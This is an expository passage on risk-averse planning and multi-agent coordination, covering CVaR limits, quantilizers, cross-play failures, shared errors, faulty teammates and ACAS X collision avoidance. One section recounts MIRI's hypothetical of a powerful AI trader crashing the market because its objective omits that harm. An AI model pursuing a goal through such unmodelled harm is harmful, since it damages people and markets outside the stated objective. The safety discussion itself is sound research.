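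When the cost is a sum over the steps of a run, low-cost steps can also offset high-cost ones. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) points out that a limit on the expected sum therefore does not guarantee that every state in the run is safe. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a standard training method that limits the average cost produced safe runs much less reliably than methods that limit a quantile, such as the cost that 90% of runs stay below. *Safety by Design* (2026) similarly requires the cost that actually occurs to stay below a threshold with high probability.

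A quantile limit controls how often the cost exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. If 90% of runs must have a cost below 50 points, the other 10% could have a cost of 60 points or 60,000.

### Planning for the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the worst losses into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 0.05, a planner minimises the average cost of the worst 5%, and at α = 1 it minimises the ordinary expected cost. The formal definition for a random cost X is

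CVaR_α(X) = min over w of { w + E[max(X − w, 0)]/α }

The best w is the cost that only the worst fraction α of runs exceed, and the second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed it.

In DecTiger, where the team maximises reward, the worst runs are those with the lowest totals:

| Policy at horizon 3 | Value | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average of worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
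| Both agents may open either door | 5.19 | 4.45% | −92.9 |
| Both may open only the right-hand door | −0.24 | 2.22% | −49.8 |
| One agent may open either door | −0.28 | 2.25% | −50.6 |
| Nobody opens a door | −6 | 0 | −6 |

For any α below 0.48, always listening has the best CVaR of the four, although it has the worst expected value.

CVaR also gives a tighter limit on the disaster probability than an average does. Suppose that costs are never negative, that a disaster costs at least C, and that the CVaR is below C. The worst fraction α of runs then includes all the disasters, so its average cost is at least Cp/α, and

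p ≤ α × CVaR_α/C

With C = 1,000, an average cost of 50 over the worst 1% of runs limits the probability of disaster to 0.05%, whereas the same average over all runs would limit it only to 5%.

CVaR adds only limited caution, because it multiplies the weight of a rare disaster by at most 1/α. At α = 0.01, a disaster with a probability of one in a million counts 100 times as heavily as in the ordinary average. With C = 1,000, this raises its contribution from 0.001 points to 0.1, which a small gain elsewhere in the tail could still outweigh unless a rule forbids the disaster outright.

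*UAMDP* (Koren, Peretz and colleagues, 2025) tested planning under a CVaR limit in share trading and retail inventory management. In trading, the largest fall in the account's value from a peak was about half as large as with the comparison methods, and the return relative to risk was better. The system also made better forecasts than those methods, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the CVaR limit.

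### Why CVaR is hard to optimise

A planner can maximise expected value by working backwards one step at a time, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages. But the worst 5% of complete runs are not made up of the worst 5% of outcomes at each step. In 2015, Chow and colleagues published a method that works backwards while tracking how the worst runs are divided among the possible next states. Other researchers used it for years, believing it was optimal.

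*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for its chosen action but the action delivers 0. A simpler example shows how such errors arise. A planner wants to maximise the average reward over the worst half of runs. It can take a sure 120 points or enter a lottery:

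- With probability one half, the lottery pays 200 points.
- Otherwise, the planner chooses between a sure 100 points and a coin toss for 0 or 400.

If the planner would choose the sure 100, the worst half of runs all pay 100. If it would toss the coin, the worst half is split equally between tosses that pay 0 and runs that pay 200, so the average is again 100. The lottery is therefore worth 100 either way, and the planner should take the 120.

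The backward method values the lottery at 133 and enters it. For every way of dividing the tail between the two branches, it picks the best action. The coin toss looks better when the tail contains most of the runs in the second branch, and the sure 100 when it contains few of them. But the planner cannot choose the action to suit the division, because the division depends on the action. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the method's failure to this kind of mismatch between the value it computes and the CVaR its policy delivers.

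### Guarantees proved in 2026

Three 2026 papers by Yaacov Pariente and Vadim Indelman handle the difficulty in different ways. All three concern a single agent with partial observations.

The first approach keeps the CVaR of the total cost and makes it cheaper to evaluate. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, simulate a policy with a simplified model and compute limits on its CVaR in the real one. If the two models' probabilities for the total cost staying below any given level differ by at most d, with d < α, and no run can cost more than b, then

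CVaR_α(real) ≤ (d/α) × b + (1 − d/α) × CVaR_(α−d)(simplified)

Suppose that α = 0.05, d = 0.01 and b = 1,000, and that the average loss in the worst 4% of runs in the simplified model is 100 points. The upper limit is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280, so a model error of one percentage point adds 180 points. At d = 0.05 the limit rises to 1,000, which equals b, and is no longer useful. Model errors add up over the steps of a run, so an error of 0.002 per step could reach 0.05 after 25 steps and make the limit useless.

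In tests on three navigation and manipulation problems, the limits separated a safe route from a dangerous one, and computing them was about 8 to 21 times faster than with the full model. In a pursuit problem called Laser Tag, the estimated model error was about 0.52, larger than the α of 0.5. The method can still compare routes by using the highest and lowest costs in the simulation, but the guarantee is weak. By the paper's formula, it holds with probability at most 0.95 × (1 − 0.52), or about 46%.

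The second approach changes the objective so that a planner can work backwards. At every step, it adds the current cost to the CVaR of the cost from the next step onwards. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, adapted three existing planners to this iterated CVaR and proved how accurate the estimates are after a finite number of simulations. The objective is more pessimistic than ordinary CVaR because it concentrates on the worst continuations of runs that were already among the worst. At α = 0.05, only one run in 8,000 falls in the worst 5% three times in a row.

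The guarantee quickly weakens as the planner looks further ahead. With five steps remaining, the error limit contains the factor

5 + 4/α + 3/α² + 2/α³ + 1/α⁴

This is 15 for ordinary planning (α = 1) and 12,345 at α = 0.1. Guaranteeing the same accuracy at α = 0.1 would take nearly seven million times as many samples at each step, ignoring a logarithmic term. The running time of the planner with the strongest guarantee already grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method suits only short horizons.

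The third approach applies CVaR to the agent's uncertainty about the current state. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, replace each step's expected cost with the average cost over the worst fraction α of the states the agent considers possible. They then add up the expected costs as usual, so existing planners only need a new cost calculation.

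In the tiger problem, for example, a lone agent that hears two noises from the same side faces a 3% chance that the tiger is behind the other door. Opening that door has an expected reward of about +6.7, but the worst 10% of cases average about −23. Listening loses only 1 point, so at α = 0.1 the agent keeps listening. After a third noise from the same side, the chance falls to 0.5%, the worst 10% of cases average about +4, and the agent opens the door.

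The factor in the sampling error is now 15 with five steps remaining, for any α. The planner introduces a second error by representing its belief with a limited number of sampled states. The bound on that error grows as 1/α but doesn't compound from step to step. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because they used 200 samples, fewer than the theory requires at α = 0.1.

The results depended strongly on the task. In a version of Laser Tag, entering a danger zone earned 10 points with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1. The expected reward for entering was therefore zero, so avoiding the zones did not raise an ordinary planner's expected reward. One such planner spent an average of 4.03 steps per run in the danger zones, while its risk-averse version spent 0.04, and both reached the goal every time. In a task that required pushing an object past an obstacle, two planners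 had about 2.8 collisions per run, and their risk-averse versions had about 1.7. But the risk-averse versions reached the goal in only 27–33% of runs, compared with 64–68% for the ordinary ones.

Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that limiting the risk at each step does not control the tail of the cumulative loss. If a hidden fault causes a loss at every step, each loss may look acceptable while the total is disastrous.

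None of these guarantees extends directly to a team. A fixed joint policy still produces a distribution of total rewards, so its CVaR is well defined, as in DecTiger. But finding the best joint policy for every α includes the case α = 1, which is the ordinary planning problem and is NEXP-complete. The third approach also relies on an agent's belief about the state, which is not enough to judge an action in a team.

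### When the reward omits the disaster

So far, the reward has included a penalty for the disaster. If the modeller forgets it, C is zero and the optimality gap has no connection with p.

Suppose the modeller of DecTiger leaves out the tiger's penalties, so that opening its door has a reward of zero. Listening is no longer worthwhile, and the optimal policy has both agents open the same door at every step, for a value of 3 × 10 = 30 at horizon 3. The agents meet the tiger at least once in 87.5% of runs, and the policy's value under the original rewards is −45. A poor solver might instead return a policy of always listening. That policy would have a gap of 36 under the faulty rewards, but it would harm nobody and score −6 under the original ones.

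The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a more realistic example in its announcement *New paper* (2015). An AI system is assigned to make money on the stock market, and its objective does not mention market crashes. A weak optimiser would probably find an ordinary trading strategy, but a powerful one might find a strategy that makes more money by causing a crash.

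### Quantilizers

The announcement describes a remedy that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor presented in 2016, the quantilizer, which is deliberately suboptimal. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

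Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The least profitable earns $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $1 million. The most profitable plan also crashes the market, but the reward does not reflect the crash.

| How the system chooses a plan | Expected profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Like the human trader | $500,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | $950,500 | 1% |
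| 0.01-quantilizer | $995,500 | 10% |
| Maximiser | $1,000,000 | 100% |

The 0.1-quantilizer gives up about 5% of the maximum profit and reduces the chance of a crash from certainty to 1%.

Taylor proved a general limit. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm, so if harm is never negative, the total is also at most 1/q times as large. For the disaster probability, this gives

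p(quantilizer) ≤ p(base)/q

If human operators cause a disaster in one run out of 100,000, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one in at most one run out of 1,000. This holds even if the reward does not account for the disaster and nobody knows which actions cause it. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. When each action's probability is capped, expected reward is highest if the top-ranked action gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

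An ordinary near-optimal policy has no such protection. A solver that guarantees a profit within $50,000 of the maximum could return the crash plan every time. The protection comes from choosing at random among many ordinary actions. In a correctly specified Dec-POMDP, a randomised policy has no advantage over the best deterministic one. But if the model omits a harm, a deterministic policy can put all its probability on the action that causes it.

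A simple way to get the same kind of protection is to draw n actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the base distribution.

### Objections to quantilizers

MIRI discusses the objection that any system aiming for a merely good result might achieve it by building a maximiser and delegating the decision to it. A quantilizer avoids this if delegation is sufficiently unlikely under the base distribution.

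A quantilizer's safety depends heavily on its base distribution, which MIRI acknowledges as a weakness. If human operators cause disasters in 1% of runs, the limit on a 0.01-quantilizer's risk of disaster is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A broader base distribution that includes unusual actions may contain better plans, but also more dangerous ones. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward.

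The limit also assumes that the omitted effects are only harmful. Suppose that half the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects average zero over the base distribution, but the actions with the highest recorded reward might all be harmful. A 0.1-quantilizer would then do 100 points of hidden harm on average.

Choosing q is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent for cases where the observed reward may be wrong. The designer supplies the agent's threshold, and the paper leaves open how an agent could set it from experience. A designer who knew how much harm each setting would cause could choose well, but quantilizers are meant for situations where the harm is unknown.

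Repeated decisions cause the most trouble for a planner. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q can multiply with each decision. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a human takes each one 10% of the time. The human completes the sequence, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If those actions have the highest recorded reward at every step, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each action separately completes the sequence every time.

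Quantilizing over complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, so the sequence occurs at most once in a billion attempts. But the same cap applies to a harmless sequence of ten excellent actions, so the system can hardly ever carry out a plan that a human would be very unlikely to produce. The factors also multiply across agents that choose independently, so if two agents each use a 0.1-quantilizer, a harmful combination of their actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

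## How do approximate policies fail when several agents run them?

An optimality gap describes a complete joint policy, so it holds only if every agent runs its part of that policy with the memory, messages and teammates the planner assumed, in a world that matches the model. A real team can violate any of these conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, small errors add up over time and across agents.

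### Mismatched halves

Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can both keep to their right or both keep to their left. Either joint policy works perfectly, but if one robot keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up on the same side and collide.

Exact planning prevents this mismatch only when a single joint policy is optimal, and here both are. Suppose a shelf makes keeping left slightly slower, so that it is worth 99 points and keeping right is worth 100. Every exact solver would then choose "keep right", but a solver that only guarantees a policy within one point of the optimum could return either. The reliable remedy is to compute one joint policy and give each agent its part, as the Dec-POMDP model assumes. Mismatches become possible when different companies train the agents, or when a fleet updates its software one vehicle at a time.

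In Witsenhausen's problem, for example, two linear pairs of rules each have a cost of 0.96. The first controller cancels nearly all of the state in one pair, and the second controller does so in the other. If both controllers use their passive rules, neither cancels much of the state and the cost rises to about 21.1. If both use their active rules, the cost is about 1.84.

Researchers test for mismatches through cross-play, in which they pair agents that trained separately. Self-play pairs each agent with its training partner. For two-agent joint policies π and ρ, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

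XP(π, ρ) = ½ [V(π₁, ρ₂) + V(ρ₁, π₂)]

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a one-step game in which two agents each choose an action and share the reward:

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
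| Agent 1: action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two optimal joint policies, "both choose 1" and "both choose 2", score 2 in self-play and −2 in cross-play with each other. In a large population split evenly between them, the average score is zero. Always choosing action 3 has an optimality gap of 1, but it scores 1 with any partner. So a policy with a larger gap can be the safer choice when the partner is unknown.

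### What happens in cross-play experiments?

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that train together develop conventions that give hints meaning beyond their literal content. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

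In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to robotics, where four agents start in the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and separate training runs settle on different ones. Agents from different runs can therefore be mismatched even though every agent sees the whole grid.

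| Task and training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players, standard method (Hu and colleagues) | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi, two players, with Other-Play and an added prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Hanabi, four players, little randomness in training (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| Hanabi, four players, more randomness in training | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| Four agents and four goals, standard method (Kang and colleagues) | 990.0 | 77.4 |
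| Four agents and four goals, with state blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

In four-player Hanabi, the method with the highest self-play score gets almost no points when its agents play with agents from other training runs, so this problem can't be detected from self-play scores.

Each remedy in the table discourages arbitrary conventions in a different way. Other-Play relabels the colours at random for each agent during training, so the agents cannot rely on a convention tied to a particular colour. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two agents score if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained in the ordinary way learn to pull one of the nine, so two trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained with Other-Play pull the tenth, because it is the only lever they can distinguish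 from the rest.

State blocking penalises practice partners for visiting randomly chosen states. The penalties force the partners to solve the task in different ways, and the main agent learns to work with all of them.

Forkel and colleagues instead add a larger bonus for random behaviour during training and remove the randomness afterwards. They prove that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the training converges to the same joint policy from any starting point, but that policy can be a poor one. In their example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if wrong. Alice can send one of two signals without losing points, give up points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If showing the pet loses 3 points, the method learns to show it, for a total of 7. If it loses 8, showing the pet would still earn a total of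 2, but the method learns to end the game for 1.

Cross-play between training runs is a limited test because the runs share a method. Wolski and colleagues checked whether differences in programming also hurt coordination by training agents with 11 working versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a newer test of coordination. The average score was 4.89 when both agents came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones, well within the margin of error. They tested only one environment and one algorithm.

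Playing with people is a harder test than playing with other runs of the same method. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two programs. The self-play agent, which scored 20.99 in cross-play with other runs of its own method, averaged 9.15 with people, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of games. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, and the team lost all its lives in 45% of games. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two different language models also failed in a small version of Hanabi because they assumed different conventions.

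Mismatches are not inevitable. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that an ordinary self-play method coped well with new teammates in HeMAC, a benchmark for teams of different kinds of agents. The danger depends on how much a team relies on conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures this reliance in Hanabi by comparing how often plays fail with the rate predicted from the literal content of the hints alone. Agents trained to read hints literally failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. Agents trained to interpret their partners more deeply failed 21.7 points less often, and experienced human players 26.2 points.

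### Errors add up over time and across agents

Suppose that at each step the team has a probability δ of making an error that lowers its reward by at most r at that step and at every later one. With a discount factor γ, an error at step t loses at most γᵗ × r/(1 − γ). Adding up the expected losses over all steps gives

expected loss ≤ δr/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δr/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of opportunities to make an error, and the other from the number of steps each error can affect. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1/10,000 and r = 1, the limit is 1 point. If the team recovers from every error within a step, only one factor remains and the limit falls to 0.01. Over a finite horizon h without discounting, the limit is δrh(h + 1)/2, or δrh if the team recovers from every error within a step.

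Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, prove a guarantee of the same form for a single agent that learns its own model and remembers only its last m observations and the actions between them. With high probability, and under assumptions about how random the world is, its optimality gap is at most

3ε/(1 − γ)² + 4(1 − ρ)^(m−1)/(1 − γ)²

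Here ε bounds the errors from learning the model and from stopping the planning calculation early. The other term accounts for limited memory, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly older observations stop mattering. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead and multiplies both terms by 100.

A team also accumulates errors across its members. If 100 agents each err independently at an average rate of once in 10,000 steps, a 1,000-step run contains 10 errors on average. A single agent completes such a run without an error about 90% of the time, but the whole team does so in only about one run in 22,000.

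Isolated errors may do no harm if teammates can compensate for them. But agents that run the same policy can err together, for example when low sun dazzles all their cameras in a situation that the policy handles badly. In the extreme case, all 100 agents err at the same step, once in 10,000 steps. The average is still 10 errors per run, but their distribution is completely different:

| Event during a 1,000-step run | Independent errors | Errors always shared |
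|---|---|---|
| At least one agent errs | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| At least two err at the same step | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| At least three err at the same step | 0.016% | 9.5% |
| At least five err at the same step | less than one in a billion | 9.5% |

A team that can tolerate four simultaneous errors almost never fails if its agents err independently, but fails in about one run in ten if they always err together. Testing one agent at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because each agent's error rate is the same in both.

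Shared errors can also help a team when the main danger is disagreement. If both DecTiger agents always heard the same noise, they would open the same door. Listening once and then opening a door would be worth 7.5 instead of −14.2, and the chance of meeting the tiger would fall from 28% to 15%.

An exactly optimal policy makes no avoidable errors, so no optimality gap accumulates. Unavoidable risks still accumulate, as when agents repeat the optimal routine in DecTiger, and a misleading signal can still affect every agent at once.

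### Lost memory and lost messages

An agent that loses its memory can fall out of step with its partner. Suppose two agents keep repeating the three-step routine for DecTiger, and agent 2 restarts after the first step. It forgets what it has heard and begins the routine again, one step behind. If agent 1 opens a door at the third step, as it usually does, the tiger's position resets, and agent 2 hears a random noise that it counts as evidence. At the fourth step, agent 2 opens a door half the time, and the tiger is behind that door half the time. This gives a 25% chance of meeting the tiger, compared with 4.45% for a whole round when the agents are in step. When agent 2 opens a door, it also makes agent 1's next noise worthless, so agent 1 is misled too, even though it never restarted.

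When the planner deliberately limits memory, Jordan and Kamgarpour's bound shows how much value a single agent might lose. The bound uses ρ = Sαβ, where S is the number of states, α is the smallest probability of moving from any state to any other, and β is the smallest probability of any observation. With S = 10, α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, ρ is 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the agent would need to remember 118 observations before the memory term fell below one point, even though any two policies differ in value by at most 20 points. The bound does not apply to the tiger problem, because listening never moves the tiger, so α is zero. In practice, the loss from limited memory depends on the problem, as the earlier comparison of DecTiger and Mars rovers showed.

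Lost messages raise the question of what an agent should do when it hears nothing from its partner. In DecTiger at horizon 2, agents that share their observations after the first step open a door only if they agree. Now suppose that each message has an independent 10% chance of getting lost. An agent without a message could trust its own noise and open a door, or it could listen again:

| Messages | What an agent does without a message | Value | Chance of meeting the tiger |
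|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive | — | 10.8 | 2.25% |
| 10% lost | Trusts its own noise | 8.5 | 4.8% |
| 10% lost | Listens again | 9.0 | 2.2% |

The two defaults differ in value by only half a point, but the risk under one is more than twice the risk under the other. The problem is difficult partly because an agent that receives a message still does not know whether its own message arrived.

A delayed message can be worse than a lost one, because it may look current. Suppose an agent hears a noise from the left and its partner reports hearing one there too. If both observations concern the tiger's current position, opening the right-hand door while the partner listens has an expected reward of +5.7. If someone has opened a door since the partner heard its noise, the report is worthless and the expected reward is −7.5. A time stamp helps only if the agent also knows when the door opened.

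An exactly optimal policy is sure to avoid bad defaults only if the planner's model includes restarts, losses and delays. It would then do at least as well as a policy that listens again after a missing message, but it could not recover the missing information.

### Faulty and hostile teammates

A joint policy is optimal assuming every agent follows its part. Suppose agent 1 runs the optimal three-step routine for DecTiger but agent 2 has failed. If agent 2 only listens, the value falls from 5.19 to −0.28. If agent 2 opens the left door at every step, the tiger's position keeps resetting, the noises agent 1 hears no longer help it locate the tiger, and the value falls to about −144. An agent that knew about this fault could raise the value to −45 by opening the left door too. Agent 1 has no way of knowing, because it observes neither its partner's actions nor the rewards, and over three steps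 random noises look much like informative ones.

An exactly optimal policy would avoid this failure only if the model included the fault. The fault could even degrade a policy that relies on precise cooperation more than it would a cruder one in which the agents work independently.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how trained teams respond to such disturbances. They trained teams without disturbances on 18 tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids, then tested them under 13 kinds of disturbance. Six altered the agents' observations, six altered their actions, and one changed the environment. The altered actions were random, chosen to do immediate harm, or learned by an adversary. Either one agent followed the altered policy with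 a weight of 20%, or every agent followed it with a weight of 10%. Across different training settings and five seeds, they ran 82,620 experiments.

Teams that performed well in normal conditions also tended to perform well under mild disturbances. This relationship weakened as the disturbances did more damage, so a small optimality gap in normal conditions is a poor guide to behaviour under a serious fault. Robustness to one type of fault also did not carry over well to others. Teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when one agent had a large disturbance, and coping with altered actions did not imply coping with altered observations. These findings are correlations across many trained teams. The tests do not cover a complete breakdown, because the faulty agent still followed its normal policy most of the time.

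The study also measured resilience, meaning how well a team performs after the disturbance stops, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. Some teams recovered well but could not cope with continuing noise, while others coped with the noise but recovered poorly. Choosing better training settings for each task improved robustness by about 35% and resilience by about 60% on average.

Sharing one set of network parameters among all agents, a common practice, tended to reduce both. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy becomes vulnerable because it relies on the other agents following the same policy. They also point out that agents with different jobs need different strategies. In further analysis, they found that sharing helped teams of identical agents, so separate policies are not always safer.

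Teams can also train with faults. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two adversaries to training. One chooses which agent malfunctions and when, concentrating on the moments that matter most, and the other chooses what the malfunctioning agent does. The paper reports better robustness on four standard test problems. This training changes the problem being solved, so the team prepares for the faults the adversaries can produce and may remain vulnerable to others.

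### A wrong model

A policy can be optimal for the simulator and bad for the world. Suppose that the modeller of DecTiger believes that each noise comes from the correct side with probability 0.85, but the true figure is 0.75. An exact solver would return the three-step routine at horizon 3 and prove that its gap is zero. The proof would be correct for the model. In the real problem, the results are different:

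| | In the model (0.85) | In the world (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the routine | 5.19 | −6.12 |
| Chance of meeting the tiger | 4.45% | 12.1% |
| Value of always listening | −6 | −6 |

An error of ten percentage points in the model's sensor accuracy nearly triples the risk and makes the "optimal" policy slightly worse than never opening a door. More planning would not reveal the problem, because the solver computes its upper bound from the same faulty model. A wrong reward table, such as one that omits the tiger's penalties, has the same effect.

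A team's model can be wrong in more ways than a single agent's, because it has to describe how the agents' observations relate to one another as well as how accurate each one is. Two agents' sensors could each be exactly as accurate as the modeller assumed and still fail together far more often than the model predicts. Data from each agent alone would not reveal this error.

Li and colleagues varied physical quantities in the environment, such as mass and velocity, and recorded each trained team's worst result across 50 simulations. A team's robustness to noisy observations or actions poorly predicted its robustness to these changes, so a team that passes noise tests still needs separate tests with altered physics.

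Learning the model from more data reduces the error, but the amount required can be very large. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's guarantee for a single agent, it grows roughly as 1/ε². Looking ten times as far ahead requires an ε 100 times smaller to keep the same limit on the gap, and therefore about 10,000 times as much data. Longer memory also makes the model harder to learn. With three possible actions and β = 0.1, each additional observation the agent remembers multiplies the data requirement by at least 900. Lengthening the memory to reduce one source of error may therefore increase the other.

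## How can rare failures of an approximate policy be found or ruled out?

Ordinary testing can rule out frequent failures, but ruling out very rare ones takes more runs than anyone can perform. Engineers therefore also use simulation, directed searches for failures and mathematical proof, all of which depend on a model of the world. They have applied all of these methods to ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. An encounter between two aircraft is a small problem of distributed control, because each aircraft has its own observations and their manoeuvres must be compatible.

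### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. It then completes N runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) gives the example of 30 samples without a failure, which still allow a failure probability of up to 10%.

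To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers therefore need about three billion hours without a failure. This would take a single machine 342,000 years. The world's jets fly just over 75 million hours a year, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), so the whole fleet would need about 40 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software because they require far too much testing.

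A single failure raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the testers would need 4.7 billion hours. In practice, engineers would fix the fault and start counting again, because the earlier hours tested a different program. The rule also assumes that test conditions match those in later use. If the agents will work as a team, testers therefore need to run the complete team, because mismatched conventions and shared errors do not show up when one agent runs alone.

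### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airlines adopted widely from the mid-1990s. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and, if they are likely to pass too close, advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical rate. Its handwritten rules are hard to change safely and cause many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. In the early 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began supporting ACAS X as a replacement. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice to airliners, ACAS Xu can also give turn advice to unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr will cover helicopters.

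ACAS X uses a table of scores instead of rules. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. For vertical advice, the state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The model assigns a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A program divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the moment of closest approach, computing a score for each advisory at each grid point, which is its expected total reward.

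In flight, the tracking software supplies a set of possible states, each with a probability. ACAS X looks up every advisory's score in each state, interpolating between grid points, and picks the advisory with the highest probability-weighted average. Suppose the other aircraft, called the intruder, is above with probability 0.8 and below with probability 0.2. If descending scores −2 with the intruder above and −60 with it below, its average is −13.6. If climbing scores −60 with the intruder above and −2 with it below, its average is −48.4, so ACAS X advises the pilot to descend.

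The calculation is fast enough for an aircraft's computer because the designers simplified the problem in several ways:

| Simplification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A grid of states, with interpolation | Details smaller than a grid cell |
| One number for all horizontal motion | How turns change the time remaining |
| An intruder that accelerates at random | An intruder that reacts to the encounter |
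| A pilot who starts to respond after a random delay | A pilot who does the opposite of the advice |
| Scores computed as if the state were known | The effect of sensor errors on later decisions |
| Separate scores for each intruder | Conflicts among three or more aircraft |

The scores assume perfect knowledge of the state from the next step onwards, so they can make waiting look better than it is. The table is therefore optimal only for a simplified problem with a single decision-maker. The proof of its optimality does not bound how far the table is from optimal in a real encounter, where two aircraft make decisions.

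A separate rule coordinates the aircraft. Every aircraft's transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. It then sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft adds a large penalty to any advisory that violates it. This prevents mismatches like two robots in a corridor stepping to the same side. TCAS uses the same rule, so aircraft with different systems can coordinate. Katz and colleagues note that sharing all measurements and choosing the best joint action would be better in principle but would require more communication and computation.

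Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but when one overtakes the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu therefore has a second table, computed in a similar way, that selects the message to send.

### What simulation adds and assumes

A simulator can run millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to fly. Its results are only as accurate as its encounter model, which gives the probability of each way two aircraft might approach and manoeuvre. Researchers built the models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model samples the starting positions and speeds, and another samples the changes from one time step to the next. Both preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly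 faster.

Engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Earlier simulations suggested that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

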